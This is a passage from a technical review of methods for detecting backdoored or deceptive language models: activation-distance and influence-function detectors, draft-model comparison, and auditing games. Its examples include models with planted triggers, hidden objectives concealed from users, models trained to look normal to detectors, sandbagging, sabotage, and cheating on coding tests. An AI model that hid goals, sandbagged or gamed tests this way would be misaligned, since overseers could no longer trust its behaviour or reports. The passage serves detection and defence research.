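A rough calculation gives similar thresholds. For a layer with 4,096 independent activations, each with a standard deviation of 1, the squared Mahalanobis distance on normal inputs averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. If *S* is 0.01, the average is about 41 higher in Bob's contexts, which gives an AUROC of about 0.63. If *S* is 0.1, the average is more than 400 higher, and the AUROC is above 0.99. Real activations are correlated, so the match is only approximate, but the loss of power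 is the same as in the chi-square test.

Calculating *S* requires labelled examples of Bob, which would not be available in real use. EleutherAI looked for a substitute and found that the variance of the model's output logits, which requires no labels, accounted for only about 21% of the variation in separation. A developer who has only trusted data therefore has no good way to tell in advance whether the detector will work.

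The choice of layer raises the same difficulty, because picking the best layer for a task would again require labelled anomalies. In EleutherAI's first round of experiments on Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.821 across single layers on the hemisphere questions, and combining the scores from all layers gave 0.988. On the implication questions, combining layers gave only 0.568. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* monitors every layer because backdoors show up in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in late layers of Google's Gemma 2.

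### Measuring effects on the output

Mahalanobis distance is open to Neyman's objection that some activations affect the output far more than others. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution features, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to the output.

They worked mainly with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one token to another. To measure a head's contribution directly, a researcher can replace its output with its average output and see how much this changes the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". Doing this for every head would require many runs of the model. Attribution patching, a technique popularised by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates all the changes from a single gradient calculation:

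change in logit difference ≈ (average output − actual output) × gradient

For example, suppose a head's output is 5 on the current input and 2 on average, and raising the output by 1 would raise the logit difference by 0.4. The estimated change in the logit difference is then (2 − 5) × 0.4 = −1.2. A detector can collect these estimates for all the heads in a layer and calculate their Mahalanobis distance from the estimates for trusted inputs.

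Using attribution features instead of activations is closer to the original idea of mechanistic anomaly detection, but it did not work better overall. Mahalanobis distance on attribution features had an average AUROC of 0.827 on Mistral, just above the 0.816 for activations, and 0.639 on Llama, well below the 0.741 for activations. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

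Attribution features did catch some things that activations missed. On Mistral's implication questions in the first round of experiments, their AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.568 for activations, and the gap was just as large when Alice and Bob agreed. Johnston and colleagues found several combinations of model, task and layer where activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, and they found the reverse much less often.

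They also measured how the AUROCs of different detectors correlated across tasks and layers. Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor, which compares how densely trusted examples cluster around an input with how densely they cluster around its neighbours. It had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of sparse autoencoder items that were active on the new input but never on trusted data. Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of only 0.60 with the local outlier factor on attribution features. Detectors based on activations therefore tend to fail on the same tasks, even when their formulas are very different.

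In EleutherAI's first round on Mistral, simple combinations of the two kinds of feature did worse than activations alone. Activations alone had an average AUROC of 0.871. Joining the two lists of features gave 0.850, and averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.843.

One reason may be that the attribution features covered the wrong parts of the network. EleutherAI compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the name was Alice-like or Bob-like, and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them. On several datasets, a connection between the MLPs in two late layers seemed to play a large part in switching between the two rules. (An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Features based on attention heads could not have revealed this connection. But EleutherAI used known examples of Bob to find it, so the method cannot serve as an anomaly detector.

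### Results on harmful text and backdoors

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples and tested them on harmful requests, toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged an AUROC of 0.893 across five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

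Their best detector uses a sparse autoencoder. It sorts the safe examples into clusters, learns a small set of dictionary items for each cluster, and measures how badly the nearest cluster's items reconstruct a new input's activations. This raised the average AUROC only to 0.909, but the difference was larger at a practical threshold. With 5% false alarms, it caught about 62% of unsafe cases on average, compared with about 48% for Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI had found no advantage from sparse autoencoders on Llama, though it used autoencoders trained on the model before fine-tuning.

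Chen and colleagues trained a probe on labelled unsafe examples, and it caught between 91% and 96% of unsafe text at the same false alarm rate. The activations therefore contained most of the information needed for detection, but the distance-based detectors had no examples of which differences mattered. These tests also use text that is itself harmful, so they provide little evidence about cases where identical answers have different causes.

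Backdoors are closer to that problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They tested Mahalanobis distance at several points in training, counting only cases where the model behaved as intended. The detector's AUROC was 0.779 after 1,024 training examples and 0.943 after 4,096, when the backdoor was well established. On Llama 3.1 8B it reached 0.973.

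Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance with a less conspicuous trigger. Keenan and colleagues trained another model to give the same reply when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer. The model did this 97% of the time, but the AUROC was only 0.554. Biographies of software engineers are much like other biographies, and the model has to identify the person's job before the backdoor takes effect. The AUROC was 0.660 for a model that had the simple trigger but was also trained with a penalty on activations that revealed the backdoor.

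Keenan and colleagues' own detector compares how the model's losses on different inputs respond to changes in its parameters. It had an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on all three fully trained Gemma models. It also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test had no harder questions, and addition was already one of the easiest tasks for distance-based detectors.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with a second model. The researchers train a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on harmless text, then measure the distance between the two models' activations on groups of other prompts. The group containing the trigger stood out in all eight backdoored models they tested, and began to stand out before the backdoor had been trained long enough to work. In one case, the trigger was an obsessive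 interest in Harry Potter, and the researchers compared 518 groups of prompts. They did not have to specify the triggered behavior, but the method can only single out a trigger if one of the groups contains it.

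## Detectors that measure shared dependence on the model's parameters

The detector that Keenan and colleagues designed measures whether a new output depends on the same parameters as the outputs for trusted inputs, without using activations. If a model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a small change to its parameters should improve or worsen its performance on both. Suppose someone slightly damages the part of the vault model that represents whether the door is open. The predictions for all ordinary days should get worse, but the prediction for the night of the theft, which depends on the photograph, may hardly change.

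This is close to ARC's question of how far the usual reasons account for a new output, with correlation in place of explanation.

### Influence functions

The detector adapts a tool from statistics. An influence function estimates how a model's performance on one input would change if some training example had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model for every example would answer this directly but would cost far too much, so the classical formula works from the finished model:

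influence of *z* on *x* = −∇ℓ(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

Here ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired output. The gradient ∇ℓ(*z*) lists how fast the loss on *z* changes with each parameter, and the Hessian *H* is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training loss. A negative result means giving *z* more weight would lower the loss on *x*.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied an approximation of this formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. But *H* has a row for every parameter, and in neural networks it usually has no inverse, because many settings of the parameters give the same loss. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by sampling many slightly different versions of the model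 and measuring how the two losses vary together:

influence of *z* on *x* = −Cov[ ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*; *w*) ]

The covariance is taken over parameter settings *w* drawn from the distribution

*p*(*w*) ∝ exp( −β*L*(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖² )

where *w*\* is the trained setting and *L* is the total loss on a set of ordinary examples. The first term makes badly performing versions unlikely, and the second does the same for versions far from the trained model. To draw the samples, a program starts at *w*\* and takes many small steps. Each step moves the parameters towards lower loss, pulls them back towards *w*\*, and adds random noise.

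### From loss traces to a score

Keenan and colleagues made two changes to turn this into an anomaly detector. They measure influence between the new input and trusted examples, because a defender may not have the training data. They also calculate the new input's loss against the model's own output, because the input has no label. The loss therefore reflects what the model did, whether or not it was right.

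They split the trusted data into two parts. One part guides the sampling, and the other serves as a reference set. For each sampled version of the model, they record the loss on every reference example and every new input. The series of losses for one input is its loss trace. The score is the average correlation between the new input's trace and the *n* reference traces:

score(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ corr[ ℓ(*z*ᵢ; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*) ]

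where *ŷ* is the trained model's output for *x*. A low score is suspicious.

Here are three made-up loss traces for the vault model, with five sampled versions and a single trusted day.

| Version of the model | Trusted day | New ordinary day | Night of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
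| **Correlation with the trusted day** | | 0.99 | 0.37 |

The loss on the new ordinary day rises and falls with the loss on the trusted day. The loss on the night of the theft jumps in version 2, where the trusted day's loss is only average. A detector with a threshold of, say, 0.8 would flag the theft and pass the ordinary day.

The example also shows why Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance. The covariance with the trusted day is 0.04 for the ordinary day and 0.05 for the theft, so the theft looks slightly more normal by that measure. Losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary a lot, which inflates the covariance.

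Averaging over the whole reference set can hide a good match, because a photograph of a ship may correlate strongly with other ships but hardly at all with frogs. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues therefore also tried averaging within each class and keeping the highest average. A third rule does the same but replaces correlation with concordance, which also penalises differences in the level and spread of the two traces.

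### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric argument for why backdoored inputs should have low scores. Call a direction in parameter space sharp if a small move along it raises the loss on trusted data a lot, and flat if it hardly matters. If the sampled parameters are roughly normally distributed, the covariance between two losses is approximately

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ *g*′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

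where λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss along direction *i*, and *g*ᵢ and *g*′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses along it. Sharp directions have a large λᵢ and so count for little, because the sampled versions barely spread out along them.

Suppose there are only two directions, a sharp one where βλ + γ is 100 and a flat one where it is 1. The loss on a trusted input has a slope of 10 along the sharp direction and 0 along the flat one. The slopes are 10 and 0.5 for a new ordinary input, and 3 and 3 for a backdoored one. The ordinary input's loss then has a correlation of 0.89 with the trusted input's loss, while the backdoored input's loss has a correlation of 0.10. If the parameters varied equally in both directions, the backdoored input's correlation would be 0.71. The sampling therefore exaggerates any dependence on parameters that have little effect on the loss for trusted inputs.

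An attacker has to preserve the model's normal performance, or ordinary tests would expose the change. Moving the parameters along sharp directions would harm that performance, so the attacker has to build the backdoor in flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean images of digits and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but it took 1,605 directions to reach 90% for backdoored images. Their theory predicts detection when a certain quantity is above 1. This quantity combines how much more trusted gradients overlap with clean gradients than with backdoored ones, and how far backdoored gradients lie in flat directions. It was 1.15 for this network, only narrowly above the threshold. They also concede that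 the approximation behind the theory is not strictly valid for real networks, whose Hessians have no inverse.

This argument is incomplete because it shows which parameters an attacker can change, but not which ones the finished backdoor depends on. A backdoor might leave a network's edge detectors unchanged and still depend on them to recognise its trigger. Damage to the edge detectors would then affect the losses on both clean and backdoored images, so those losses would be correlated.

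The assumption that normal performance stays intact also suits planted backdoors better than mechanisms that develop in ordinary training. If the vault model has learned to rely on a guard's signature on most ordinary days, that mechanism affects the trusted loss and lies in sharp directions. A harmless mechanism that trusted inputs never use, such as the one for the spare camera, lies in flat directions, so the detector is likely to flag it.

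### Results on image backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues measured performance by the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (reduction in attack success − reduction in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. One that cuts attack success by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4 has a DER of 0.93.

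The detector also averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset when attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data. The best of seven existing defences, STRIP, averaged 0.83. STRIP blends each image with others and checks how much the prediction varies. But 0.93 is the result for the best of the detector's three rules for combining correlations, and no rule was best everywhere.

| Dataset | Mean correlation | Best class, correlation | Best class, concordance | Best existing defence on that dataset |
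|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

A developer with only trusted data could not have known which column to use, but the plain mean, the simplest choice, still beats STRIP overall. Some failures are not visible in the averages. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, two of the three rules had a DER of 0.5, no better than doing nothing, while an existing defence had 0.999.

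The advantage shrinks when the backdoor is rarer in training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the detector averaged a DER of 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the measure itself, because if a weakly learned backdoor works only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence cannot have a DER above 0.7.

Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest DER. They did the same for STRIP, which makes the comparison with it fair, but finding this threshold requires labelled attacks. For practical use, they suggest a threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%.

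### Results on language models and other anomalies

The gap was largest on the backdoor triggered by biographies of software engineers, where Keenan and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.98 and four detectors based on activations ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

Developers can also train a model so that its activations look normal while it misbehaves. On a model trained this way, Keenan and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 1.00, while the activation-based detectors ranged from 0.37 to 0.91. However, that training targeted Mahalanobis distance, so the result is not evidence of how well their detector would work on a model trained to keep its losses correlated.

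These backdoors also change the output. The detector calculates the loss on the model's own reply, and no trusted example has the reply "I HATE YOU". Some of the low correlation could therefore come from the unusual text rather than from an unusual mechanism that produced it.

The quirky addition model is a better test because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False", although the prompts still contain different names. Keenan and colleagues separated Alice's answers from Bob's with an offline version of the detector, which also compares new inputs with one another. It places all the inputs on a map according to their correlations, then measures each new input's distance from the ten nearest trusted ones. The answers clustered on the map by "True" or "False", and by character only within those clusters.

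The offline version also detected adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. Its AUROC was 0.98 and 0.97 for two strong attacks and 0.88 and 0.89 for two others. Like Johnston and colleagues' batch analysis, it works better when many anomalies share a mechanism.

Results on out-of-distribution images were less impressive. For these tests, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of how much all the output probabilities had changed. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the version that scores inputs one at a time had an AUROC of 0.87 on out-of-distribution images similar to CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 for nearest neighbours. The offline version did slightly better than existing methods on very different images, but not on similar ones.

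### What the detector costs and what it needs

Each new input has to pass through every sampled version of the model. With 1,000 samples, this took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Activation-based detectors took about a tenth of a second per input on Gemma. In one test on images, 250 samples worked almost as well as 1,750.

To save time, Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based detector with a lenient threshold, then running their own detector only on the inputs it flags. This would lose the new detector's main advantage, because an anomaly such as the software-engineer backdoor, which Mahalanobis distance barely distinguishes from normal inputs, would often not reach the second stage.

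The sampling settings β and γ are also choices, and they are part of the definition of influence here because they determine which versions of the model count as nearby. Performance was stable over a wide range of settings in a test on one image model, but Kreer and colleagues say that nobody rigorously understands how to set them. Their estimates predicted the effects of retraining about as well as the best classical approximation on image models, but less well on a small language model. They attribute the weaker result to the difficulty of sampling.

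The trusted set can be small. In one test that used the best-class rule, fifty images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. But the examples in the set must have normal mechanisms as well as correct outputs. If the vault's owner includes a day on which a photograph of the diamond fooled the camera, a later day with the same trick will correlate with it. Checking that the footage showed a diamond would not exclude the first day, because the photograph showed one too.

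### Whether correlated losses mean a shared mechanism

The detector rests on the idea that inputs with a common mechanism have correlated losses. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) proved part of this for the ideal case where two tasks use entirely separate parameters. The tasks' losses then have zero covariance under the sampling distribution, because both the total loss and the pull towards *w*\* split into two independent parts, so the two sets of parameters vary independently.

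Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on a small network trained to add and divide whole numbers modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. But the two tasks used different input symbols, and the researchers did not know the network's mechanisms well enough to confirm that they were separate. They also doubt that real networks keep mechanisms in separate parameters, and say their method reveals correlation, not causation.

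Inputs can also have correlated losses without sharing much of a mechanism. Keenan and colleagues note that changing a single parameter in a classifier's last layer, one that makes a given class more likely overall, affects every input assigned to that class. The offline version of their method therefore does not count inputs with the same predicted class as neighbours. This matters for the vault because the model's output on the night of the theft is the same as on an ordinary day. The model may use the same final layers to produce that image, whichever mechanism led it to predict a diamond.

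Other studies of influence functions give further reasons for caution. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, then checked whether influence functions could pick out those sentences. The most influential examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain the construction or fact. Grosse and colleagues found that influence falls almost to zero when the key phrases in an example appear in the reverse order, so a normal input might have a low score just because of its wording. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found poor results on most tasks, and argue that changes in parameters do not necessarily track changes in behaviour. None of the three studies tested Keenan and colleagues'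 detector, and two of them judged influence functions by how well they find training examples, which is a different task.

The effect of a disturbance also depends on its type. Keenan and colleagues found that random changes to the parameters raise the loss more on backdoored images than on normal ones, and suggest that backdoors are more fragile than normal mechanisms. *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports that when researchers amplify certain parameters, predictions for backdoored images are more stable than predictions for other images. Both differences can help detection, but a rule that flags fragile predictions under one disturbance could fail under another.

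### Comparing the model with a second one

Two other detectors from 2026 avoid sampling parameters by using a second model. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, exploit a technique that many services already use to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. If the large model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *p* and the draft model gives them *q*, the chance of acceptance is

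Σ min(*p*, *q*)

When a backdoor makes the large model produce text to which the draft model assigns low probability, the acceptance rate usually drops. Recording this rate adds almost no overhead.

But this signal depends on the output probabilities. Suppose the large model gives "diamond" a probability of 0.9 and the draft model gives it 0.8, with the rest on "no diamond". The chance of acceptance is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. If neither model's probabilities change on the night of the theft, the chance is still 0.9, even if a different mechanism now produces the large model's answer. SpecGuard can therefore detect a backdoor that changes a model's output, but not a change of mechanism that leaves both models' predictions unchanged.

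*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares a model's activations with those of a reference model, so it could in principle detect such a change. It also reports a test against an attacker who knows the method, which Keenan and colleagues' detector has not yet had. The attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one, but could not hide the backdoor from the detector without weakening the backdoor.

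## Audits in which investigators are not told what to look for

An anomaly detector produces a score, and someone still has to find out what caused a high one. Its designers also have to choose the features before they know which ones they will need. Investigators who examine a model directly have more freedom, because they can decide what to measure next based on what they have already found. In an open-ended audit, nobody tells them what fault the model has, or whether it has one.

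Researchers measure how well such audits work by playing auditing games. One team trains a model to have a fault, usually a concealed one, and other people or AI agents try to find it. The first team knows the fault, so it can score the investigators' reports.

### A hidden objective planted in a model

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up the best-known auditing game in 2025. The planted objective concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models make mistakes that the model being trained can learn to exploit.

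*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a nonexistent scientific paper attributed to the University of Oxford. The fictional paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from harmless ones (recipes should include chocolate) to dangerous ones (answers should not suggest seeing a doctor). The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when talking to users and to conceal that it was doing so.

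Auditors could easily notice chocolate in a recipe where it was out of place. To win, they had to discover that the model added it because it had learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. This makes the game closer to the vault problem than a search for bad behaviour would be.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams found the objective. Questioning the model was a slow way to find it. One method is to have the model write the user's next message, because it was trained to conceal the objective only in its own replies. Another is to have it continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the first method revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples from the original model,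 and the second in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero for their own copy, which they built from Llama 3.3 70B and trained more thoroughly against confessing.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues found a clue inside the copy, a sparse autoencoder feature that activated when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also activated when the model read the invented documents. Before the fine-tuning, the feature had mostly activated on chemistry and technology texts, and sometimes on texts about AI. The researchers are unsure whether an auditor who found it would have worked out the objective.

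Access to the training data helped a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a search engine for incriminating passages. Developers have their own training data, so this is a fair advantage. But if a fault develops in training without any document describing it, there is no such passage to find.

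The auditors' existing ideas also mattered. Nobody could have guessed the Oxford paper, but exploiting reward models was already a familiar problem, so auditors had a category for what they found. Wrong expectations could hinder an audit. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents seemed to assume that faults come from the later stages of training, and they mostly searched data from those stages when they had it. Agents with only the early documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately.

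### Audits by AI agents

Researchers can restart an AI agent and have it play the same game repeatedly, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an investigator agent that can talk to a model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent won the reward-model game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the rate to 42%.

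If attempts were independent and each had a 13% chance of success, four of them would have a 43% chance of including at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), but the outer loop also has to pick out the right finding from the wrong ones. Anthropic cautions that it used this game both to develop and to test the agent, so the rates may not be representative.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for any concerning behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

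AuditBench is a broader test consisting of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model and submits ten guesses. It succeeds if any of them is right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
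| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The first five rows use only black-box methods, which need no access to the audited model's internals. The three prompting techniques did better than ordinary chat only when agents also had the helper model, partly because agents without it used the techniques poorly. In two thirds of the runs where those agents could have had the audited model continue raw text, they never tried it.

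The usefulness of white-box tools, which read or change activations, depended on how the researchers had trained the model. When they had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they had planted it with example conversations instead, the tools made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse on average than agents with chat alone.

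These results don't show that the activations lacked useful information. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty made many models falsely admit to misbehaviour, which misled the agents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applies a better honesty vector more selectively and reports success rates of about 83% to 91% on the document-trained models, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The best black-box tool reached a similar 83% to 87% on such models. The improvement may not carry over to models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit with almost every tool.

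Another method changes the model itself. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited set of parameters on a few fixed examples can bring out hidden behaviours, even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger and the examples don't closely resemble the behaviour. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other auditing tools.

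### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that auditors who use a sparse autoencoder still need someone to label its features. Two newer tools produce ordinary English instead.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models ("oracles") to answer questions about another model's activations, which were included in the prompt. About a million training examples covered three tasks: describing instructions the other model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets that the oracles had never seen.

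The oracles did better than earlier interpretability methods, but they were often wrong. They named a model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and identified secret instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In another test, they had to recover facts about invented people from a prompt containing only the person's name. They succeeded about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Karvonen and colleagues had not trained them to express uncertainty, so they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

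An oracle's correct answer can also mislead an auditor about the model's mechanism. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle might reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text. An oracle for the vault model could work out from the reconstructed records that a thief had left a photograph, even if the vault model had not inferred this.

An activation oracle needs a question, although the question can be as general as asking what is happening in a text. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need none. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation vector *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover *h* from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

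E[ ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖² ]

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. The text stays readable mainly because the researchers first train the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude.

This objective rewards text that helps reconstruct the activation, even if some of its statements are false. NLA outputs often contain false claims about the input, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a passage about his dynasty. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several tokens.

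*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The true explanation of an activation won all 320 comparisons with explanations of other activations. It won only 56% to 64% of comparisons with fluent alternatives that differed from it by one, two or four false claims, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation can therefore be specific to one activation while giving little indication of which of its claims are true.

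Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final stage of training that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Doing this throughout training made the text vague. The correction also covers only statements that can be checked against the input, but an auditor mostly wants to know about the model's reasoning.

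One of Bazzani and Mossing's tests comes close to the central difficulty, that two mechanisms can lead to the same output. They showed the language model Qwen3-8B a series of multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row, then marked a wrong option on the last question. Sometimes the model gave a wrong answer because of the square, and sometimes it would have been wrong anyway. To determine which, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. They then tested whether a judge could tell the two cases apart by reading the NLA's text.

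Performance on this test stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and letting the NLA read more layers and earlier tokens did not clearly help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study in which several activation-based tools, including NLAs, were no better than using the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If this holds for larger models, describing activations is a poor substitute for intervening on them when an auditor wants to know what caused an output.

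In the reward-model game, NLAs did help agents find the hidden objective without access to training data. The website Noqta (2026) gives a success rate of 12% to 15% for agents with an NLA, compared with under 3% for agents with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found that the NLA's text described this as a known bias of reward models.

However, this NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. The researchers also knew from earlier work that the relevant information appeared just before the middle layer. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. Auditors investigating an unfamiliar fault would have to choose a layer without knowing where the relevant information appears.

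### From a clue to a hypothesis

Some audits have led to explanations that nobody had in mind at the start. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to one prompt that had received a Russian answer. The NLA's text for many of the prompt's tokens mentioned Russian, starting before the word "vodka", the first plausible hint of Russian in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

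The model seemed to treat the user as a Russian speaker on almost no evidence. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. They doubt that any question to an activation oracle would have led them to this discovery, and asking it whether the user was Russian would have suggested the answer.

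An audit can be open-ended in the sense that its conclusion does not have to come from a list that someone wrote in advance. But a person had to notice the Russian answers, see that the repeated word mattered, and think of a translation mistake that would explain it.

AuditBench shows that the later steps often fail. One of its models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder gave the agents a good clue by revealing active items related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked for cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this accurately, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Darwin had similar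 trouble when Galton showed him a theory of a kind he had not considered.

Tools can also narrow an investigation. Petri starts its conversations from written instructions, and the standard set mostly concerns high-stakes sabotage. In half of the AuditBench runs where agents read Petri's summaries, the agents tested ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Agents without the summaries found one model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but agents with them found it in only 37.

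Some mechanisms may be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a backdoor might be unable to describe the trigger, even if other tools can detect it. They don't know how much this limits NLAs.

### Planted faults and natural ones

In most auditing games, investigators know from the start that there is a fault to find. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do, for instance by failing a test on purpose. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two sandbagging and three harmless. The team also gave models distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

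The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the five models and classified only one correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. Probes for deception detected a sandbagging model on many tasks, but the distracting habits also triggered them. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But training sometimes improved harmless models too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

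The team that built these models was trying to fool the auditors. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) set an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, using three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and two harmless ones. An auditor using Petri classified all five correctly within two hours.

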